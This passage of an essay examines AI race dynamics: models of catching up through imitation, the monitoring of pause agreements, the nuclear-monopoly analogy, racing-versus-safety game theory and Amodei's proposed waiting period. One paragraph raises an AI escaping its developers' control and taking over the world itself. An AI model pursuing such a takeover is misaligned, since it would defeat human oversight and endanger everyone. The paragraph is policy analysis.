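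Gan uses the distinction to study whether two rival powers could agree to pause the development of the most advanced AI. In the model, the follower improves partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader:

follower's speed = a + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by imitation. Imitation slows as the follower gets closer, because less is left to learn, and stops if the follower takes the lead.

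Suppose the leader is 100 points ahead and stops. The follower gains 3.4 points a month from its own research and closes 13.3% of the remaining gap by imitation, so it starts at 16.7 points a month. At that pace it would catch up in six months. But when the gap is down to 50 points, it gains only 10 points a month. If its own research stays at the same speed, the catch-up time from a gap of G is

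ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

In this example, that is 12 months, twice the calendar lag.

Gan's main calculation also starts with a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12, but assumes the follower's own research accelerates. The follower then closes 10.6% of the gap each month by imitation, which accounts for 81% of its initial progress. Gan inferred these percentages rather than measuring them, using the six and 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Imitation's share is sensitive to the lag. In the simpler version with constant research speed and the same 12-month catch-up time, the share would be 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag.

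Two followers with the same lag can therefore be very different competitors. A follower that was also six months behind, but had as much computing power as the leader and did all its own research, would catch up in 4.4 months. It would take less than six months because it would have more computing power than the leader had when the leader made the same progress.

A leader can slow down much more if its follower depends on imitation. At full speed, the leader in Gan's model puts half its computing power into making its AI more capable. It could cut that share to about 0.9% and still never fall behind, because the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability. Better security would also give the leader more time by slowing imitation. Halving the rate of imitation raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's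 research capacity raises it to 13.3.

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1 and covers the second half of the scale in about three months. By Gan's equations, a follower that stayed exactly six months behind would trail by about 0.06 at the start and 0.71 at the end. A lag that makes little difference early in a takeoff could therefore leave the follower far behind in capability later, even if the lag stays the same length.

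### When a pause makes a lead less secure

A pause has the opposite effect. Neither country's AI improves, so the gap in capability does not change, but both keep acquiring chips. If the follower then secretly broke the agreement, it would have more computing power and would catch up sooner. In Gan's example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two.

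Inspectors can deter cheating only if they are likely enough to discover it before the follower catches up. Gan gives each country a payoff of 3.2 for cheating successfully, 2.5 for cooperating and 1 for racing openly. A cheater who is discovered in time also gets 1, so a 32% chance of detection makes cheating no better than cooperating. But the less time the follower needs to catch up, the more closely inspectors must monitor to have that chance, and there is a limit to what each country will pay for monitoring.

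With Gan's assumed costs, the agreement stops being worthwhile when the catch-up time drops below about 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. It would stay worthwhile until month 25.5 if the follower also agreed to match the leader's safety research, and until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth starting. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts.

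If the two countries are equally capable, any secret progress immediately puts the country that cheats ahead, so whether an agreement can last depends on how big a lead has to be to be decisive. In Gan's example, they can't sustain an agreement if a lead of six months of full-speed progress is decisive, but they can sustain one until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months of such progress.

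Overtaking the leader may not be decisive. Gan considers a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause while the leader keeps waiting. The follower passes the leader after a year, but then has nobody to imitate and must rely on its own slow research. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead would matter only if the follower could use it before then.

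### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a temporary lead of this kind between July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, and August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a government committee's 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy, described the American position as a monopoly.

However, the United States had very few bombs. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives one set of stockpile figures, and Gartner compiled a higher set in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

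| Year | Weapons, Department of Energy | Weapons, Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

According to official figures, the United States added four weapons to its stockpile in 1947 and 120 in 1949, bringing the total to 170. The fastest growth during its nuclear monopoly therefore came in the year the monopoly ended. The stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013).

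Production was slow partly because the wartime project had fallen apart. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, describes the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in early 1947 as "but a shell of the wartime organization". Most of its well-known scientists had left in 1945. The Commission's scientific advisers learned that there had been no real work on new kinds of weapon since the war, and the country seemed to have barely enough uranium ore to keep making a modest number of bombs. The United States had a monopoly because it knew how to build a bomb, but it also needed ore, factories and staff to build an arsenal.

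When the United States was proposing international control of atomic energy at the United Nations, its stockpile was "still tiny," according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Liminal 1946* (2013). *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein 2025) describes President Truman as determined never to use the bomb again if he could avoid it. In July 1948, a few weeks after the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, military leaders asked Truman for custody of the bombs. He told them "this isn't a military weapon" and turned them down two days later. In September he tacitly approved a policy that left the decision to use atomic bombs to the president, but he also told military leaders that he would use them if it became necessary.

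A more ruthless president might have got more out of the nuclear monopoly. One participant in Grace's discussion argued that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, and that American bombers would have had to get past strong air defences. Nobody can settle this, but given the stockpile figures, a quick victory in 1946 or 1947 looks doubtful, though the case for one in 1949 is stronger.

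Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. The comparison gives his case limited support, because the United States was the only nuclear power for four years and still could not make the Soviet Union lift the Berlin blockade quickly. An AI monopoly could be more useful if the AI could design weapons and help build them, but a leader only weeks ahead would have far less time than the United States did.

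### Weapons, theft and sabotage

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. Level 30 might be decisive against a rival at level 15 but not against one at level 29. If so, a leader would need to get many levels ahead, which is much harder than reaching each level first.

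They also argue, drawing on work by Jeffrey Ding and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Robotics has progressed relatively slowly, so better AI may not let a country manufacture those weapons quickly. The American nuclear monopoly supports this argument, because the United States was far ahead in knowledge but had few bombs. The argument applies much less to hacking, because a country can copy software as soon as it works. A short lead is therefore more likely to be decisive if the leader can disable its rivals' weapons by hacking than if it has to build more weapons than they have.

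A decisive advantage is especially hard to gain over a rival with nuclear weapons. If the rival has 200 warheads and the leader destroys 99% of them, two are left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a leader might need a swift and very large lead in AI to overcome nuclear deterrence. They also warn that AI could weaken deterrence by helping a country find an enemy's submarines and missiles, or attack the enemy's command systems before it could respond. A leader that was confident of doing all this could have a decisive advantage even if its economy were no larger than its rival's. But it would be taking an enormous risk, because it could not test the whole plan in advance.

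A follower can also try to steal the leader's AI. AI companies are generally at level two or three on a five-level security scale that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, and only level five would keep out determined attacks by the most capable states. They conclude that competitors may always be able to catch up by stealing a model, provided they can use and improve it. That condition matters a great deal in a fast takeoff. If the leader's AI becomes twice as capable every three months, and a thief needs three months to put a stolen model to work, the thief will be using a model half as capable as the leader's and will have to keep stealing newer ones to stay even that close.

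Rivals that could not catch up with the leader through theft could still hold it back through sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a country that fears domination to consider cyberattacks, covert sabotage or even missile strikes on data centres. A missile strike could stop work at the data centre it hit almost at once, and no country can reliably prevent such a strike by a powerful enemy. The leader might therefore slow down under the threat of attack before its lead became decisive.

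But a rival has to know when to act, and a leader that keeps its discoveries to itself gives little warning. A takeoff that lasted a week would leave only days to notice it, decide what to do and attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that AI projects may become much more resistant to hacking and sabotage, leaving missile strikes as the only credible threat. A rival might then start a nuclear war over a data centre that it had wrongly identified as dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect sabotage only to delay AI, since better chips and algorithms would eventually let developers manage without huge data centres. Sabotage is therefore a serious obstacle to a takeoff that lasts years, but a much weaker one if the takeoff lasts days.

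Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a very fast takeoff also makes a country more likely to lose control of its AI, and that it has a decisive advantage only if it keeps control. This is a good reason for a government to doubt that it would benefit from winning the race. It is less reassuring for everyone else, because the AI might then gain the advantage itself. From the beginning, Kokotajlo thought that an AI in the leading project might take over the world, though he did not expect a group of people to do so.

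## How the expected advantage changes behaviour in a race

Companies and governments have to decide how fast to develop AI before anyone knows whether a short lead will be decisive, so they act on the advantage they expect. Their incentive to hurry depends on how much better it is to come first than second. Even a very valuable technology gives them little reason to hurry if whoever reaches it second gains almost as much.

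Suppose two laboratories are racing and each has a 50% chance of winning. One could skip some safety tests, which would raise its chance to 60% but add a risk of an accident that would leave it with nothing. First prize is worth 100 and second prize 20. If the laboratory runs the tests, it can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. If it skips them and avoids an accident, it can expect 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. A risk-neutral laboratory, which cares only about the average result, will accept an added risk of up to 8/68, or about 11.8%. If second prize is worth 80 instead, the expected values are 90 and 92, and the laboratory will accept an added risk of only about 2.2%.

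Extra value that goes to both racers makes them more careful. If both of the original prizes rise by 1,000, to 1,100 and 1,020, hurrying still gains the laboratory 8. But it now has far more to lose in an accident, so it will accept a risk of only 0.75%.

The rival has the same choice. Suppose each laboratory that hurries adds a separate 5% risk of a disaster in which both lose everything.

| Who hurries | Second prize worth 20 | Second prize worth 80 |
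|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 each | 90 each |
| One | 64.6 for the one that hurries, 49.4 for the other | 87.4 for the one that hurries, 83.6 for the other |
| Both | 54.2 each | 81.2 each |

When second prize is 20, each laboratory does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither hurried. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a similar table to present the case for racing before arguing against it. When second prize is 80, each laboratory does better by being careful, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related point in a footnote, where they argue that losing is much less frightening if AI gives no decisive strategic advantage, because the winner cannot dominate the losers, who may catch up in time.

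A mistaken belief in a large first-mover advantage can do as much damage as a real one. If second prize is worth 80 but one laboratory thinks it is worth 20, that laboratory will hurry, and its careful rival will get 83.6 instead of 90.

### Rushing, giving up and waiting

Competing to be first can eliminate the advantage of being first. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed this in 1985 for two companies deciding when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time. Suppose the first company to adopt gains £10 million if it adopts in year one, £25 million in year two, £40 million in year three, £55 million in year four and £60 million in year five. The second to adopt gains £25 million in every case. A company with no rival would wait until year five. But if one company plans to do that, the other can adopt in year four and gain £55 million instead of £25 million. The company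 that planned to wait can then do better by adopting in year three. Each has a reason to adopt before the other until the date reaches year two, when adopting first earns no more than adopting second.

The smaller the difference between the first and second companies' gains, the less they rush to adopt early. If the second company gained £55 million, neither would have a reason to adopt before year four. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from going first is small enough, both companies may be able to wait and adopt late together. With more than two companies, the rush does not always make the gains equal.

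A patent race is harsher because the loser may get nothing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reviews economists' work from the 1980s on how racers respond to each other's progress. Suppose a follower can see that it is behind and that the leader can match anything it spends. The follower can't win, so it gives up to save money, and the leader can then slow down because nobody is chasing it. Even a small lead can have this effect.

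A follower has more reason to continue if it can leapfrog the leader. If a different method gave it a 30% chance of overtaking, a patent worth £100 million would justify spending up to £30 million on that method. In some models of technology races, companies try hardest when they are level.

In these models, a long and visible lead could calm a race by discouraging competitors who are behind. The prospect of losing should discourage an AI developer less than it would a competitor in a patent race, because an AI developer that comes second can still sell its model and learn from the leader's. Chinese AI developers have kept competing for years despite trailing American ones by months.

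Sometimes each company would rather follow. Suppose a product costs £100 million to develop and £65 million to copy, in line with Mansfield's estimate of the average cost of imitation. If each company will earn £120 million from the product, the pioneer's profit is £20 million and the follower's is £55 million, so each waits for the other to develop it.

The companies can wait years for one of them to go first. Suppose each loses £5 million for every year in which neither has the product. Following gains a company £35 million more than leading, so waiting is worthwhile if the other company has at least a one-in-seven chance of going first within the year. In equilibrium, where neither company can gain by changing its plan, each goes first at a rate of about one in seven a year, and on average 3.5 years pass before one of them does. The delay uses up the extra gain from following, just as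 the rush used up the gain from leading, and leaves each company with an expected gain of £20 million, the same as if it had gone first at once.

### Skimping on safety

In these examples haste and delay cost money, but haste in AI development could also cause a disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of that danger in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability, which depends on luck, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s builds the first AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

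A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The difference between the first two payoffs, e, is the team's enmity, or how much it minds losing. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both of two teams know that one of them has a capability lead of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival can win only by choosing less than s − Δ. The rival prefers to do that if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, its payoff from letting the leader win. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore

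s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, it can afford 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. A longer lead and a smaller prize gap both allow more safety.

The formulas give these average risks when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1:

| Enmity | Neither team knows any capabilities | Both teams know both capabilities |
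|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, a result that the abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* describes as surprising. A team that knows nothing about capabilities chooses a middling level of safety, but a leader that knows its rival is just behind gives up almost all safety. More teams also add to the danger. When teams know each other's capabilities and enmity is 1, having five teams shrinks the average lead and raises the risk from 67% to 83%.

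The percentages are illustrative, because the model assumes that an AI built without safety precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Each team also chooses its safety level only once, whereas a real laboratory could slow down, see whether its rival did the same, and revise its choice.

### When restraint can last

Fudenberg and Koh allow for this. In their model, two companies choose their speed of development at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. When the more capable company is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. A company with capability A whose rival has capability B earns

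profit = e^(αA − βB)

Here α is how much a company gains from its own progress and β is how much it loses from its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both companies earn more if they advance together.

If both race, they outrun safety. If they pace themselves, they advance only as fast as safety does and run no risk. Should one of them be ahead, it may wait for the other to catch up first. Suppose the risk of disaster is a constant λ per unit of time whenever the leading company is ahead of safety. There are three possibilities:

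- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race, and no equilibrium based only on their current positions keeps them pacing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

The lower limit is the extra growth in profit that both companies get when both race. If the risk is smaller than that, racing is worth it even for the two companies combined. The upper limit is the extra growth a leader gets from its own speed when its rival races regardless. The difference between the limits is (1 − g)β, so it depends on how much each company loses when its rival advances.

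With g at 0.5, and with α − β held at 1 so that joint progress is equally valuable in every case, the limits are:

| α | β | Only racing | Either | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | λ below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 | λ above 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | λ below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | λ above 1 |
| 4 | 3 | λ below 0.5 | 0.5 to 2 | λ above 2 |

Stronger rivalry widens the range of risks at which the companies can get stuck in a race that both would rather avoid. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and the risk is equivalent to a constant λ of 0.9. Two companies that start level would each earn about 16% more if both paced than if both raced. But if a company that is slightly ahead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too.

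Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier, because pacing then sacrifices less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in this example, the two limits fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and from 1 to 0.2. Patience can also help if the danger grows as AI gets further ahead of safety, because the worst risks of a race then come later.

Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that can see each other's models only after a delay, so that one can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. In the same example with a constant λ of 0.9, and assuming a company at full speed gains one unit of capability a year, their formula implies that pacing can last only if companies can hide their progress for no more than about seven months. If λ is 0.6, the limit is about one month. The example discounts future profits very heavily,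 so these times are not estimates for real companies.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that openness helps. The results differ because only Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies can respond to what they see. A company that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, but if it can see that the rival has slowed down, it can more safely slow down too. Outside evaluators who see a laboratory's unreleased models could therefore help, especially if they report whether the laboratory is keeping to an agreed pace.

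The model assumes that both companies know how large the risk is. A company that thinks λ is 0.3 will race even if the true figure is 3. The model also leaves out imitation, so a company that pulls ahead in secret keeps its lead for as long as both race at full speed. If the rival could quickly copy what it had missed, a company would gain less by cheating, and restraint would be easier to sustain.

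### Does a weaker advantage make AI safer?

If rivals will soon copy a leader, the leader loses little by slowing down. This is the main reason to expect that a weaker first-mover advantage would make AI development safer.

A weak first-mover advantage encourages restraint only if rivals believe it is weak. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports slowing down but writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A government that shares this fear, or that expects a decisive strategic advantage, may race even if its rivals show restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a country should not treat its rivals' behaviour as fixed, because its own racing makes them more likely to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, slowing down is worthwhile if the rival will respond to it, but a mistake if the rival will race regardless.

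Easy imitation can also discourage useful investment. Suppose a project costs £100 million and would earn £150 million if nobody could copy it, but only £90 million if rivals copied it at once. A company that expected immediate copying would not fund it. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might welcome this, but the same problem affects safety research. Suppose a new way of testing models costs £50 million to develop and is worth £30 million to its developer and £20 million to each of three rivals. It is worth £90 million in total, but no company would develop it for its own benefit. Secrecy would not help, because most of the value comes from letting others use it.

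Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that competition can solve part of this problem through what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks people who join because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also says a leading company has more of this influence, though being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy also encourages its rivals to race to superintelligence. Amodei has a commercial interest in the argument, and his evidence is mostly his own experience of recruiting. But if he is right, a company can gain from safety work that its rivals copy.

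One argument for racing, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, is that slowing AI might also slow safety research, because safety researchers need advanced models to study and those models may eventually do some of the research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at the same speed whatever the companies do. If safety progress partly depends on having better AI, pausing would improve safety less than the model implies.

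### Amodei's proposed wait

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His November essay outlines a law to slow them down. Under one provision, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to help improve later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the proposal and welcomes it as a first step, but thinks the wait is too short.

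The effect on a single company depends on whether its rivals wait too. An American laboratory that is 30 days ahead of another would end up 30 days behind if it alone waited 60 days and lost all that time, but would keep its lead if both waited. Amodei therefore wants a law that applies to everyone, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). In the meantime, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) links the gap between 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation to pressure from investors and competitors. Companies could also break such a law without outsiders noticing, since it would restrict what they do with a model internally. Amodei's plan would require them to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees.

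A company that had to wait before using a new model would not lose all that time, because its researchers could keep using the previous one. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new model. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both sets of figures come from models by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

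An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Suppose they are seven months behind, the average since 2023, and the law delays only American companies, by 126 days. The American lead would shrink to just under three months. A lead of only four months would disappear. In practice, Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat too, because they learn partly from American models.

According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz agrees. By the figures above, a seven-month lead would outlast a 60-day wait, but perhaps not a much longer one if the agency later extended it. The value of the remaining lead would depend on how fast AI is advancing by then.

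David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of advisers on science and technology, says Amodei's plan amounts to "regulatory capture". He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the plan does not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned about smaller models too, especially those people can download and modify. Sacks's objection is stronger against compulsory audits than against the wait, because the wait would not affect a company that never builds a frontier model.

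Other critics think the plan does far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's 14 days inadequate. He makes what he considers an optimistic assumption, that six more generations of models stand between self-improving AI and extremely dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would set the company back by at most 84 days. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two, which neither 14 nor 60 days would provide.

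Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing.
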